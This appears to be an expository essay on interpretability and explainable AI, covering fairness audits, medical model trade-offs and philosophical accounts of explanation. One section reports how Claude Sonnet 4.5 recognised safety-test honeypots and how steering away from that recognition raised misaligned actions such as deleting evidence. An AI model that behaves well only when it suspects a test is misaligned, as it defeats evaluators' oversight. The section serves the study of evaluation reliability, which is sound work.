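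### A small fairness audit

An auditor can compare how a model treats different groups, which makes fairness look like the easiest of these goals to measure, but a difference in treatment can have more than one cause. Babic and colleagues imagine a hospital that treats the sickest patients in a flu outbreak and then notices that it refuses Black patients four times as often as White patients. They point out that the White patients might be sicker, or the hospital might more often miss serious illness in Black patients.

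Suppose a network makes these decisions for 1,000 patients in each group, and refuses 100 White patients and 400 Black patients. The refusals alone fit both possibilities:

| Possible situation | Group | Refused | Seriously ill | Seriously ill but refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White patients are sicker | White | 100 | 900 | 0 |
| White patients are sicker | Black | 400 | 600 | 0 |
| Network misses ill Black patients | White | 100 | 900 | 0 |
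| Network misses ill Black patients | Black | 400 | 900 | 300 |

An auditor who later finds out which patients were seriously ill can distinguish the two situations without looking inside the network. In the first, the network makes no errors, and the hospital's rule explains the whole gap. In the second, the network misses a third of the seriously ill Black patients and none of the White patients.

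The hospital has not learned why the network misses them. A sensor may give less accurate readings on dark skin, in which case the hospital needs a better sensor, and retraining on more patients with the same one may achieve little. Or the training data may have included too few Black patients, and a new sensor would waste money. Investigators can test some of these explanations without examining the network's internals, for instance by replacing the sensor's reading with a laboratory measurement and running the network again. Looking at the internals might suggest explanations they had not considered.

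The audit also depends on knowing who was really ill. If the auditor relies on doctors' diagnoses, and the doctors overlooked the same patients as the network, the miss rate will look like zero. Lenders have an even harder problem, because a bank sees whether the people it approved repay but never finds out whether the people it refused would have. To measure how often it wrongly refuses people, it would have to lend to a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse.

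When groups are small, a gap in miss rates can also arise by chance. If there had been only nine seriously ill patients in each group, and the network had missed three Black patients and no White ones, the miss rates would still be 33% and 0%. But if three misses fell at random among the eighteen patients, all three would be in the Black group about one time in ten.

### The dispute in medicine

When doctors choose between a more accurate model and one they can follow, these goals can conflict. London argues that any preference for a less accurate model puts patients at risk. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance of a benefit that makes up for this risk. He thinks patients care more about whether something works than whether their doctor knows why. A study with citizens' juries gives him some support, since people were less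 inclined to put interpretability above accuracy in healthcare than in other settings.

Hatherley and colleagues reply that a diagnosis helps a patient only if a doctor acts on it properly. People often reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well, and studies find this especially among experts and when the algorithm seems opaque. Suppose that doctors on their own find 80 of every 100 cancers, an opaque model finds 95 and an interpretable one finds 90. If doctors follow the opaque model in half of all cases and otherwise rely on themselves, they find 87.5 on average:

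$$0.5 \times 95 + 0.5 \times 80 = 87.5$$

If they follow the interpretable model in nine cases out of ten, they find 89:

$$0.9 \times 90 + 0.1 \times 80 = 89$$

The less accurate model then saves more patients. But this result depends on invented figures for how often doctors follow each model's advice. If doctors followed the opaque model in more than 60% of cases, it would save more, so a hospital might gain as much by persuading its doctors to trust it. Hatherley and colleagues reject a blanket preference for accuracy, but they do not claim that interpretable models are always better. Their position is closer to London's than their language suggests, since he rejects a blanket preference for simplicity.

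They also mention Cynthia Rudin's argument that the trade-off is largely a myth, because simple models can often match neural networks on data made up of meaningful, structured features. Grote thinks this is less likely for medical images, where a decision tree is a poor substitute for a network.

Grote thinks opacity matters when it prevents a doctor from judging whether to overrule the model. When a doctor and a model of similar accuracy disagree, the doctor needs to know whether the model is relying on something medically sensible. A saliency map is of limited help because it highlights a region without showing what in that region is important. Some popular kinds of saliency map also changed little when researchers replaced the trained network with an untrained one, so they can't have been showing what the network had learned.

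Grote therefore prefers models that are interpretable by design, with reservations. His main example is a network for mammograms that compares each lesion with typical examples and shows the doctor which parts it compared. Its makers scored it on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Radiologists scored 0.91 and the network about 0.84. He notes that nobody had shown how well an unconstrained network would have done, or whether doctors made fewer mistakes with this one. Too much information can also make it harder for people to spot errors, even in fairly simple interpretable models.

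Both sides can agree that a particular case could be settled by a trial in which a hospital randomly assigns doctors to the opaque model or the interpretable one and counts how many patients recover. The trial would treat interpretability as one means among others, as Krishnan recommends, and might well show that the interpretable model works better. Grote's point about transfer would still apply, because the model that works better at one hospital might not do so at another.

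### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

Every method so far assumes that a model behaves in use as it does in tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model that Anthropic released in September 2025, put this assumption in doubt. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the safety report for the model, describes 100 artificial scenarios, known as honeypots, that give a model an opportunity to act unethically. In one, the model works for a company and has been sharing its techniques improperly, and it could delete the evidence during a maintenance window without leaving a record. The earlier Claude Sonnet 4 took misaligned actions (harmful actions of this kind) in about 11% of the scenarios, while Sonnet 4.5 took none.

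But in more than 80% of its responses, Sonnet 4.5 remarked that the scenario looked like a test. By the same arithmetic as before, a clean record on 100 prompts gives an upper bound of about 3% on the failure rate, but here the bound applies only to situations that the model is likely to recognise as tests. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tested an early version, could not rule out that the model behaved well partly because it recognised the tests.

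Anthropic's goal was explicit: to find out how the model would behave if it did not take the scenario for a test. Its researchers used steering vectors. To make one, they gave the model the sentences "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario", recorded the activations at the end of each, and subtracted one set from the other. They then subtracted a multiple of the result from the model's activations $a$ at every step of the test:

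$$v = a_{\text{fictional}} - a_{\text{real}}, \qquad a' = a - c\,v$$

If $c$ is too small, nothing happens, and if it is too large, the model produces nonsense, so the researchers adjusted it by trial and error to get the largest effect without serious damage. They made four vectors from pairs of prompts and took ten more from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few items from a large learned set. They chose items that seemed related to tests or fiction, such as one labelled "Living in a simulation or dream".

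Subtracting any of these vectors made the model mention tests less often. Some also raised the rate of misaligned actions to as much as 8–9%, though most produced between 1% and 5% or none. As a control, the researchers subtracted ten random vectors of the same size, taken from the autoencoder. These reduced mentions of tests by less and led to no misaligned actions, so the effect was not simply due to disturbing the network.

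Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why the company's interpretability team has turned from reverse-engineering networks to practical problems. It gives a stronger version of the story, in which the tests measured the model's ability to recognise tests instead of its alignment, and steering revealed a true misalignment rate of roughly 8%. Anthropic's results support the general point but not quite the number. The 8–9% is the highest result among fourteen vectors, at strengths the researchers chose to produce large effects. It shows that the clean record was fragile, but does not estimate how often the model would misbehave in real use.

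The results also varied by test. On 50 prompts about sabotaging research, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested every time. Steering raised its rate of misaligned actions from zero to a few percent, compared with over 40% for Sonnet 4. On a test about financial crime, the rate stayed at zero even with steering. Anthropic concludes that recognising tests explains part of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour and that the model had also improved in other ways.

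The researchers obtained these results without fully understanding the network. They could not follow its calculations, and Anthropic says it does not yet understand how recognising a test affects the model's decisions. Recognising a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles. This lack of understanding limits what the experiment establishes. Anthropic cannot definitively rule out that the vectors mix recognition of tests with ethical behaviour, in which case subtracting them would also have removed some of the model's ethics. The steering may have made the model reason slightly worse too. A better account of what the vectors represent would help to decide between these possibilities.

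Access to the internals was useful, but the first sign of trouble was in the model's own text, which anyone could read. Text is not always enough, however. In the maintenance window scenario, the unsteered model refused to delete the files and did not mention a test, but after steering it deleted them. This suggests, but does not prove, that the model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

The alternative to looking inside the network is to build tests that a model cannot distinguish from real use. Anthropic says it needs these too, because even a perfect understanding of how a model behaves in contrived situations would not give enough confidence about real ones. Google DeepMind expects such tests to be very difficult to build, at least in the long term. A later model, Claude Sonnet 5, mentions being tested significantly more often than its predecessors did. Anthropic reports that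 the model seems largely able to distinguish tests from real use in its internal representations, but that the effects on its behaviour have so far been modest.

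## The reply that networks can be explained like other scientific objects

Erasmus and colleagues argue in *What is Interpretability?* that networks can be explained in the same sense as anything else scientists study, and that people who call for an explanation usually have one already but don't understand it. Anthropic's researchers, for example, could read every activation in Claude Sonnet 4.5 but could not say how recognising a test affected its decisions. Erasmus and colleagues would say that the researchers could still explain its behaviour.

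Erasmus and colleagues want to resolve a paradox. Many researchers assume that accurate networks have to be complex, and that complex networks are harder to explain. If people should trust only what they can explain, they have the least reason to trust the most accurate networks, even though accuracy seems like a reason to trust a network. Erasmus and colleagues reply that complexity doesn't affect whether scientists can explain something.

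### Four accounts of explanation

Philosophers of science have worked on explanation since a 1948 paper by Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim. Erasmus and colleagues complain that machine-learning researchers have "reinvented the wheel" by ignoring this work, and take four well-known accounts (or "models") of explanation from it. All four link an explanans (what does the explaining) to an explanandum (what is explained), but they differ over what belongs in the explanans and how the two are linked.

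On Hempel and Oppenheim's *deductive* account, we explain something by deducing it from true premises that include at least one law. For example, we can explain why a steel ball starts to roll across a flat table from the law that magnetic fields attract ferrous metals and the fact that someone has brought a magnet near the ball. Hempel later added a *statistical* account for laws that only give probabilities. A mutation in the BRCA1 gene makes breast cancer more likely, so it can help explain why a patient who carries it has the disease, although nobody could have deduced that she would get it.

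The other two accounts are about causes. On Wesley Salmon's *causal* account, an explanation cites the processes that led to an event, such as sound waves travelling through air, and the interactions in which those processes changed each other. For example, noise cancellation works because a second sound wave, the inverse of the first, interferes with it. On the *mechanistic* account, an explanation describes the parts of a system and what each part does, with no gaps between the starting conditions and the result. To explain how a cell makes a protein, a biologist describes how messenger RNA binds to a ribosome and each later step until the ribosome releases the finished protein.

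### A network that rates breast density

Erasmus and colleagues apply all four accounts to a network that rates breast density on mammograms. Dense breast tissue is a risk factor for cancer and can hide tumours, but radiologists often disagree about how dense a breast is. Constance Lehman and colleagues at Massachusetts General Hospital and MIT trained the network, a standard image classifier called ResNet-18, to copy expert ratings. The first 17 of its 18 layers are convolutional, so each applies the same small sets of weights to every part of the image. The last layer turns the results into a score for each of four categories (fatty, scattered, heterogeneous and dense).

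The team had 58,894 mammograms from 39,272 women. They used 41,479 for training and 8,677 for testing, according to *Mammographic Breast Density Assessment Using Deep Learning* (2019), and then put the network to work in the hospital. MIT News' *Automated system identifies dense tissue, a risk factor for breast cancer* gives its agreement with the radiologists on all four categories and on a simpler division into dense (the last two categories) and non-dense:

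| Setting | Four categories | Dense or non-dense |
|---|---|---|
| Test mammograms | 77% | 87% |
| Use in the clinic | 90% | 94% |

The network may not account for all of the improvement in the clinic. Radiologists there saw its rating before accepting or rejecting it, and some may have accepted ratings they would not have chosen themselves. In a separate experiment, five radiologists rated 500 of the test mammograms without seeing the network's ratings. The network's agreement with their consensus was 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.67 on the full test set and 0.85 in the clinic. Disagreement doesn't necessarily mean the network's rating is wrong. Lehman points out in RSNA's *Artificial Intelligence Used in Clinical Practice to Measure Breast Density* that radiologists judge density by eye and their judgements vary.

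A made-up network with two inputs shows what a deductive explanation of a rating looks like. The inputs are the amount of white $x_1$ and the amount of grey $x_2$ in a mammogram, each on a scale from 0 to 10. (Dense tissue tends to show up as thick white lines and patches, and fatty tissue has more grey.) The network has two neurons, and it combines their activations $h_1$ and $h_2$ into a score $s$:

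$$h_1 = \max(0,\ 2x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ 3x_2 - x_1), \qquad s = h_1 - 2h_2$$

It rates the breast as dense if $s$ is above 3 and as non-dense otherwise. These rules serve as the laws. The particular facts are that this mammogram has $x_1 = 4$ and $x_2 = 1$. It follows that

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ 7) = 7, \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ -1) = 0, \qquad s = 7 - 2 \times 0 = 7$$

Since 7 is above 3, the network rates the breast as dense. The explanation is complete, and it also shows what would have changed the rating. If the amount of grey had been 2, the activations would have been 6 and 2, the score 2, and the rating non-dense.

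For the real network, the same kind of explanation would list every weight, every connection between nodes, the value of every pixel in the mammogram, and the rule that the network outputs the most probable category. A standard ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights and does about 1.8 billion multiplications to classify one small photograph. A person doing one multiplication a second without a break would need about 57 years to check the deduction.

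The statistical account instead explains why the network's ratings are usually accurate. Erasmus and colleagues would treat details of the training procedure as the statistical laws and the mammograms used for training as the facts. For a causal explanation, they count the operations of each layer as processes and the signals between nodes as interactions. A mechanistic explanation could describe the network as a whole, its nodes and layers, or the circuits of the computer it runs on. They recommend describing the nodes and layers, because a mechanistic explanation normally stops at the level that people in the field treat as basic.

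### Why complexity is supposed to make no difference

Erasmus and colleagues' main claim is that making an explanation more complex doesn't make the phenomenon less explainable, though it may make the explanation worse or harder to understand. They call this the indefeasibility thesis and defend it separately for each account.

The argument is simplest for deduction. If a conclusion follows from a law $L$ and some facts $E$, it also follows from $E$ and any set of more detailed laws that together entail $L$. Adding friction, the initial distance of the magnet and the laws of motion to the explanation of the steel ball would make it longer, but the deduction would still be valid. Even irrelevant premises don't make a deduction invalid. If someone explains why salt dissolved and adds that a magician had put a hex on it, the explanation is worse, but the conclusion still follows from the ordinary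 law about salt.

Erasmus and colleagues make a similar argument about the causal and mechanistic accounts, writing, "Complex mechanisms are mechanisms no less." A biologist who discovers extra steps in the making of a protein, for example, hasn't shown that there is no mechanism.

The statistical account is more awkward, because a new fact can change the probability. Suppose (the figures for implants are invented) that the network agrees with radiologists on 87% of mammograms but on only 30% of those that show an implant. The 87% gives a researcher some reason to expect agreement on the next mammogram. If the researcher then learns that the patient has an implant, the probability falls to 30%, so it is surprising if the network still agrees. Erasmus and colleagues say that a low probability makes the explanation less good but leaves the event explainable. Earlier in the same article, however,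 they say that the BRCA1 mutation couldn't explain a patient's cancer if it made the cancer less probable, and Hempel required a high probability. Their thesis therefore holds for statistical explanations only if they drop the requirement of high probability. This matters little for any one rating, because the network always gives the same output for the same mammogram, so the deductive account covers it.

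Complexity clearly does matter on a fifth account. In *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, Prasetya turns to the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who thought that scientists explain by deriving many phenomena from a few patterns of argument. Newton's laws, for example, explain the motion of the planets, the tides and thrown stones. The breast-density network does badly by this standard, because it covers only one kind of image and the deduction needs a separate premise for every weight. Prasetya concludes that such networks are not explainable in Kitcher's sense.

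Erasmus and Brunet (2022), in *Interpretability and Unification*, answer that a theory may unify a lot or a little, but "Unimpressive explanations are still explanations." They add that the science of networks does unify to a degree, since the ResNet-18 design works for many tasks and can sort images into over 1,000 categories. This second point helps less than it seems to, because most of the premises in the deduction are weights. A ResNet-18 that recognises dog breeds has the same kinds of layers as the breast-density network and is trained by the same method, but its weights are different.

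Similarly, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observe in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that practitioners understand well the code that defines and trains an image classifier, which can be under 100 lines long, but not the millions of weights it produces. So there is a unifying explanation of how networks come to classify images, but it doesn't explain why one of them rated a particular breast as dense. Prasetya and his critics agree that it is better to ask in what sense networks are explainable than whether they are.

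### Whether a list of weights answers anyone's question

A radiologist who asks why the network called a breast dense would not be satisfied with 11 million numbers. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, helps explain why. Räz treats an explanation, to a first approximation, as an answer to a why-question, and points out that people can use the same words to ask different questions. The radiologist may want to know why the network rated the breast as heterogeneous rather than scattered. A developer may want to know why it gave this rating when last month's version gave another. The weights contain the information needed to answer both questions, much as a full list of a company's transactions contains the reasons for its bankruptcy, but somebody still has to find the answers. In the small network a reader can do this in a minute, which is why the deduction there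 feels like an explanation.

The radiologist may even be asking about the patient. *Towards Benchmarking Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2022) starts from the same deductive account as Erasmus and colleagues but concludes that a network cannot produce a scientifically valid explanation, because it learns from examples and has no theory to deduce anything from. The two conclusions are compatible, because one can deduce from the weights that the network will rate a breast as dense without learning anything about why the breast is dense.

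Erasmus and colleagues come close to raising this problem themselves. Some philosophers think that explanations are the causes themselves rather than descriptions of them. On that view, every network has an explanation simply because it exists. This would make the indefeasibility thesis true, but Erasmus and colleagues reject the view as irrelevant to what people want when they ask for explainable AI. One could say much the same about a list of weights, because people who asked for explainable AI already knew that the weights existed, and most knew that the output followed from them.

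The best defence of the thesis is that it corrects the request, since nobody would have answered a request for understanding with a list. But then the paradox about trust comes back. Erasmus and colleagues say there is no cause for worry if trust requires only explainability. Someone who thinks trust requires understanding will still believe that the most accurate networks are the hardest to trust. The thesis gives them no reason to change their mind, since complexity still makes understanding harder on that thesis.

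A stricter definition of explanation could exclude a list of all a network's weights and activity values. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) suggests that researchers should at least be able to find a description more compressed than such a list. By this standard, the deduction for ResNet-18 fails as an explanation for any audience. Nobody yet knows whether a good compressed description exists. Lillicrap and Kording compare tic-tac-toe, where three rules are enough to avoid ever losing although there are 255,168 possible games, with Go, where nobody has found a short set of rules for playing well. They report that researchers could not easily shrink networks trained on a large collection of everyday photographs below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and that even the shrunken networks made no sense to a human reader.

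Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, borrows a phrase and calls the network a "mathematical glass box". Anyone can see every operation, but cannot tell from this what the parts contribute to the decision. Zerilli also cites the psychologist David Marr's warning that some systems consist of so many processes acting at once that their interaction is its own simplest description. If the breast-density network is like that, the list of weights is the best complete explanation anyone will ever have, and the indefeasibility thesis, though true, would not help a radiologist.

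### Explanations that suit their audience

Pragmatists about explanation, such as the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, hold that an explanation must suit the people it is for. On some versions of this view, a deduction that nobody can follow doesn't explain anything. Erasmus and colleagues reply that scientists can already choose among the four accounts according to their aims. They also want to define interpretation using the structure the accounts share.

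Their main reply is that even if a person who understands something must have an explanation of it, as most philosophers of understanding agree, it doesn't follow that a person who has an explanation must understand it. This is correct, but it doesn't refute the pragmatists, who may have other reasons for thinking that an explanation must produce understanding. An example from the philosopher Henk de Regt is more persuasive. A student who says that increased carbon dioxide causes global warming has given the right cause, but may not know how carbon dioxide causes warming. It is natural to say that the student has explained global warming, at least in outline, without understanding it.

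The example appears in Páez's *Axe the X in XAI*, the most direct attack on Erasmus and colleagues. Páez wants to replace "explainable" in "explainable AI" (XAI) with "understandable". He argues that the claim that networks are scientifically explainable is "either trivial or false". It is trivial if an explanation is just whatever produced the output, and false if it means that people can always state a true explanation.

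One of Páez's weaker objections to the deductive explanation is that nobody can know it is true, because many settings of the weights in the hidden layers would be about equally accurate and nobody can verify which one the network has. This is a mistake, at least for people who have the network. A hospital that uses it can open the file and read the weights, even though many other settings may fit the training data equally well. An outsider who sees only the outputs may not be able to tell which setting the hospital is using.

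Páez has a stronger objection when he says that weights are not laws. Hempel insisted that a law must be general, and that joining particular facts together does not make them a law. "The first neuron in this network has weights 2 and −1" is a particular fact. Erasmus and colleagues could repair the explanation by counting the weights among the facts and using a general rule as the law, such as the rule by which every neuron of this type computes its activation. The deduction would still work. But engineers chose this mathematical rule, and nobody discovered it by studying nature. *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* points out that philosophers developed their accounts of scientific explanation mainly for concrete phenomena.

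The same worry applies to the two causal accounts. Páez says that talk of signals passing between nodes is only an analogy, since the signals are numbers and the process is a calculation. The computer's circuits do have causes and effects, but the same calculation can use different circuits each time it runs. This is a fair objection to Salmon's account, which requires a physical process that is continuous in space and time, but it is less convincing against causal explanation in general. If copying activations into a language model changes its answer from Rome to Paris, it is reasonable to say that the activations caused the change. Páez himself thinks that a theory of causes based on what would have happened otherwise suits networks better than Salmon's. Erasmus and colleagues avoid making such a theory their main account because it involves rating explanations partly by how deep or satisfying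 they are, and they don't want those ratings to affect what counts as explainable.

Páez's case against the statistical explanation seems right. If a reliable cat detector labels a photograph "cat", its reliability is a reason to believe the label but doesn't explain how the detector arrived at it. Erasmus and colleagues avoid this problem by explaining the network's accuracy instead of a single rating. Páez replies that Hempel's account was meant for single events, and that they never show how details of training could serve as statistical laws.

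Páez instead makes understanding the goal, and judges it by whether people can say what would have happened with a different input, predict new outputs, or fix faults. He thinks people can often reach this understanding with a surrogate model, a simpler model that imitates the network. The surrogate only has to be, in a phrase he takes from the philosopher Catherine Elgin, "true enough" for the purpose.

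One possible surrogate for the small network is the rule "dense if there is at least twice as much white as grey". The rule is much easier to remember than the equations, and it gives the same rating as the network for 116 of the 121 combinations of whole numbers from 0 to 10, or about 96%. But for the mammogram with 4 units of white and 1 of grey, adding a second unit of grey would change the network's rating to non-dense, while the rating under the rule would stay dense. A radiologist using the rule would therefore be wrong about one of the cases closest to this patient's.

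Judging understanding by performance also lets researchers find out when a popular method doesn't provide it. Páez cites a study in which saliency maps helped people very little in predicting a network's output on new images. In another experiment, people who saw only counterfactual explanations did no better than people who saw no explanation. People who saw rules got better at identifying the factor that decided the system's advice, but not at predicting its advice in new situations. Páez thinks such results support using surrogates that show how the inputs are related. The results also suggest that even rules don't always produce the ability he equates with understanding.

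### How far the comparison with science holds

Networks differ from other scientific objects in that all their parts are already known. A biologist explaining how a cell makes a protein doesn't know what all the parts are, and finding them is much of the work. The developers of the breast-density network know every node and equation exactly, so they could have written out the node-level mechanistic explanation on the day training finished. This makes the claim of Erasmus and colleagues easier to prove but less interesting.

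A deduction from the weights is also hard to test, because it amounts to running the network again on paper and can go wrong only through a copying or arithmetic error. *Put it to the Test* (Boge and Mosig 2025) uses the history of scurvy to illustrate what scientific explanations can add. In the eighteenth century the naval surgeon James Lind showed that lemons cured the disease, but for more than a century the remedy sometimes failed for no apparent reason. People had boiled the juice, stored it in copper or replaced Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes. The discovery of vitamin C in the 1930s explained these failures. Boge and Mosig want explanations of AI systems to be testable in the same way. The hospital would benefit from a comparable discovery about its network, for example that the network relies on a feature that a new scanner displays differently. The weights determine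 whether it does, but someone reading a list of them wouldn't notice.

The comparison with science works better for explanations above the level of single neurons. The hypothesis that a group of neurons in the breast-density network detects thick white lines could be false, and researchers could test it by switching the group off. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that neuroscientists look for mechanisms in brains even though brains are black boxes too. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that AI researchers should also look for mechanisms, because explaining a network piece by piece doesn't show how it works as a whole. They think people need to know how the whole network works for safety.

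Researchers studying networks have big advantages over neuroscientists because they can record everything in a network and repeat any experiment exactly. Lillicrap and Kording agree that understanding an image classifier must be far easier than understanding a brain, but they doubt that success in other sciences is a good guide. Physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure because its atoms are interchangeable and keep no trace of their distant past. Cells in a brain may all be different and carry the effects of a lifetime of learning, and the same could be true of the neurons in a trained network. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* takes the more hopeful view that networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract and understand. The indefeasibility thesis does not favor either view, because the list of weights would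 count as an explanation either way.

### What remains of Krishnan's argument

Krishnan argued that "interpretable" has no precise meaning because people do not say what they have to understand. Erasmus and colleagues specify that they have to understand an explanation, and philosophers have given precise accounts of what counts as one. They also show that a network's size does not imply that its outputs have no explanation, which answers people who describe networks as inexplicable in principle.

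The trouble in Krishnan's argument came from the word "understand", but Erasmus and colleagues leave it to others to say what makes an explanation understandable, though they grant that it depends on the person. Páez gets further here, because researchers can measure how well someone predicts new outputs. But there is no single measure. An engineer may predict outputs well and a radiologist badly, or the radiologist may do well on ordinary mammograms and badly on unusual ones. This fits the view that interpretability is a relation between a model, an audience and a purpose better than the view that it is a single property a network has by itself.

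The reply doesn't affect Krishnan's distinction between causes and justifications. The deductive explanation of a ResNet-18 is almost exactly the kind of answer she compared to a description of firing neurons. A radiologist could accept all 11 million premises and still not know whether the breast is dense. The agreement figures and a second look at the mammogram are more useful for deciding that, as one would expect from Krishnan's argument about other means.

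## Definitions that try to hold the concept together

Krishnan doubted that anyone could judge a formal definition of interpretability without first having an adequate account of the concept. Several groups have tried to supply the definition, the account or both. Erasmus and colleagues start from explanations and ask what it means to interpret one. In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero and colleagues start from models and list conditions a model must meet to be interpretable. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability have the narrower aim of defining the kind of explanation their field is looking for.

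### Turning one explanation into another

Erasmus and colleagues define interpreting an explanation as producing another one that is easier to understand. They call the original explanation the interpretandum and the easier one the interpretans. By their definition, a network is interpretable if someone can interpret an explanation of it in this way.

A *total* interpretation changes the explanans, the explanandum and the process that links them. Suppose an explanation concludes that a variable $v$ is relevant to a breast-density rating. A reader who doesn't know what $v$ stands for can't understand that conclusion. If the reader learns that $v$ means "radiologically white tissue", replacing $v$ with that phrase throughout gives a new explanation with a new conclusion. A *partial* interpretation leaves at least one of the three parts unchanged, usually the explanandum. For example, a mathematician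 who finds a shorter proof of a theorem from the same premises has given a partial interpretation.

Unlike a partial interpretation that keeps the explanandum, a total interpretation is no longer about what the person asked, so somebody has to show that understanding the new explanandum helps with the old one. Erasmus and colleagues suggest that one could explain ratings by the density of the tissue instead of its whiteness, as long as the swap is justified. It usually is, because dense tissue shows up white. But silicone implants also show up white, and if the network were responding to an implant, the density explanation would be wrong, even though it would be easier to understand.

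Interpretations can also be *local* or *global*. Erasmus and colleagues call one explanation local relative to another if it explains only a subset of what the other explains. For example, Newton's law of gravitation explains the force between each of the 28 pairs of planets in the solar system. Someone who only cares about the seven pairs that include the Earth can multiply the gravitational constant by the Earth's mass once and use a law with one fewer quantity. Similarly, if a network has learned to compute $|x|$, a local interpretation for positive numbers is that the output equals the input.

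Most tools that researchers describe as local also *approximate*. To approximate a network $f$, they look for a simpler function $g$ whose outputs are close to those of $f$, for example by making the total squared difference small:

$$\int_X (f(x) - g(x))^2\,dx$$

A weighted sum is usually too simple to imitate a whole network, but it may imitate the network well enough near a single input. To imitate the whole network, researchers often use a decision tree. They generate many inputs, record the network's outputs, and train the tree to give the same outputs. A tree with enough branches can imitate a network as closely as desired, but the trees that imitate useful networks tend to be very large.

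Erasmus and colleagues think that once the imitation is practically exact, it becomes interpretation by *isomorphism*, where the two explanations have the same structure in a different form. The only gain is familiarity, but that can help a lot. Most people can work out 47 × 19 on paper but would struggle with XLVII × XIX. So someone can understand one of two equivalent explanations and not the other.

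The small breast-density network from earlier shows how these types combine. It computed a score from the amounts of white $x_1$ and grey $x_2$, and rated the breast as dense if the score was above 3:

$$s = \max(0,\ 2x_1 - x_2) - 2\max(0,\ 3x_2 - x_1)$$

If there is at least three times as much white as grey, the second term is zero and the score is exactly $2x_1 - x_2$. This formula is local and exact. It gives the right score of 7 for the mammogram with 4 units of white and 1 of grey. One more unit of grey takes the mammogram out of the region where the formula holds. The formula then gives 6, which is still dense, but the network gives 2. The surrogate rule from earlier, "dense if there is at least twice as much white as grey", is global and approximate, since it covers every mammogram but gets a few wrong. A radiologist who wants to know what would change this patient's rating can't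 rely on either without knowing where it fails.

### A low bar for interpretation

This definition covers much of what researchers do, since heatmaps, pictures of what a neuron responds to, weighted sums fitted around one input and distilled decision trees all count as ways to get from a hard explanation to an easier one.

Erasmus and colleagues suggest that researchers' preference for simple models comes from trying to satisfy clinicians, patients and the general public at once. Simplicity may be the only thing that helps such a mixed audience. If researchers wrote a separate interpretation for each group, a hospital might keep its complex network.

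The definition, however, excludes very little, because the new explanation only has to be more understandable than the old one. Sorting 11 million unlabelled weights by layer is an improvement, but nobody would say that it makes the network interpretable. So the definition describes an activity but doesn't specify how much of it is enough. Erasmus and colleagues acknowledge that assessing whether an interpretation has succeeded requires first deciding which features of an explanation provide understanding.

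Approximation causes a further difficulty. A deductive explanation needs true premises, and a rule that gets even a few cases wrong is not a true statement about the network. Strictly speaking, the rule explains its own ratings, which resemble the network's. Erasmus and colleagues can allow for this because they treat approximation as a kind of total interpretation, which changes what is being explained as well as the explanation. But a patient who receives the approximate explanation learns why a similar rule would have rated her breast as dense, not why the network did.

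### Four symmetries

Barbiero and colleagues think the field is "ill-posed" because existing definitions say that people should understand a model but don't give engineers any principles for designing one. They want to define interpretability by symmetries, which are changes that leave something important the same. For example, turning a square by 90 degrees doesn't change its shape. Their symmetries include translating a model's variables into a person's words and throwing away irrelevant parts of the input. Under their definition, a model is interpretable for a user if it satisfies four symmetry conditions.

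The condition they call *inference equivariance* is about predicting outputs. The user has a mental model $f_h$ of what the real model $f$ does, and a translation $\tau$ from the real model's variables into familiar terms. The user can simulate the model if

$$\tau(f(x)) = f_h(\tau(x)) \quad \text{for every input } x$$

On the left, we run the model and translate its output. On the right, we translate the input and let the user work out the answer. Mathematicians say that the two routes "commute" if they always give the same result.

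Barbiero and colleagues illustrate this with a small table. The user translates $X_1$ as "the digit is a one", $X_2$ as "the digit is red" and $Y$ as "the digit is even":

| Digit | $X_1$ (one) | $X_2$ (red) | Probability that $Y = 1$ (even) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 in another colour | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 in another colour | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If we run the model first on the 0 that isn't red, it outputs $Y = 1$, which translates as "even". If we translate first, we get "not a one and not red", and a user whose rule is "even unless it's a one" also answers "even". This rule also works for the other two digits. A user who thinks only red digits are even gets the red 0 right but the other 0 wrong, so that user can't simulate the model.

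The condition has to hold for every input, because a wrong rule can match the correct rule on all three digits in the table. For example, another user might think that any digit that is red or isn't a 1 is even. Only a red 1 would reveal the mistake.

Barbiero and colleagues say that being able to predict outputs is necessary but not enough, and they use the other three conditions to deal with difficulties it leaves open. One difficulty is that nobody can check every input of a realistic model. Even at 10 by 10 pixels, there are $2^{100}$ possible black-and-white images, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$, and a computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years. They wrongly say that this would take more evaluations than there are atoms in the observable universe, which common estimates put at around $10^{80}$. The comparison holds only for square images of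 at least 17 by 17 pixels.

They respond with *information invariance*. The idea is to replace the input $X$ by a much smaller summary $Z$ that keeps everything relevant to the output. If the model also classifies a red 1 as odd, colour never matters in the digit example, so $Z$ can be $X_1$ alone, and there are two cases to check instead of four. In the language of information theory, the requirement is that

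$$I(Y; X \mid Z) = 0$$

This means that, for someone who already knows $Z$, the rest of the input provides no further information about the output.

The translation may also be wrong even though the predictions are right. Suppose a user mixes up the two input variables and takes $X_1$ to mean "red" and $X_2$ to mean "one". The rule "even unless it's red" then matches every row of the table, so this user predicts the model's output perfectly while believing that a black 1 is red. *Concept-closure invariance* excludes such cases by requiring a word and its translation to apply to the same objects, so "black" can be translated as "noir" but not as "un". Engineers can meet this condition with a concept bottleneck model, which must first predict concepts that people have named and then compute its output from them.

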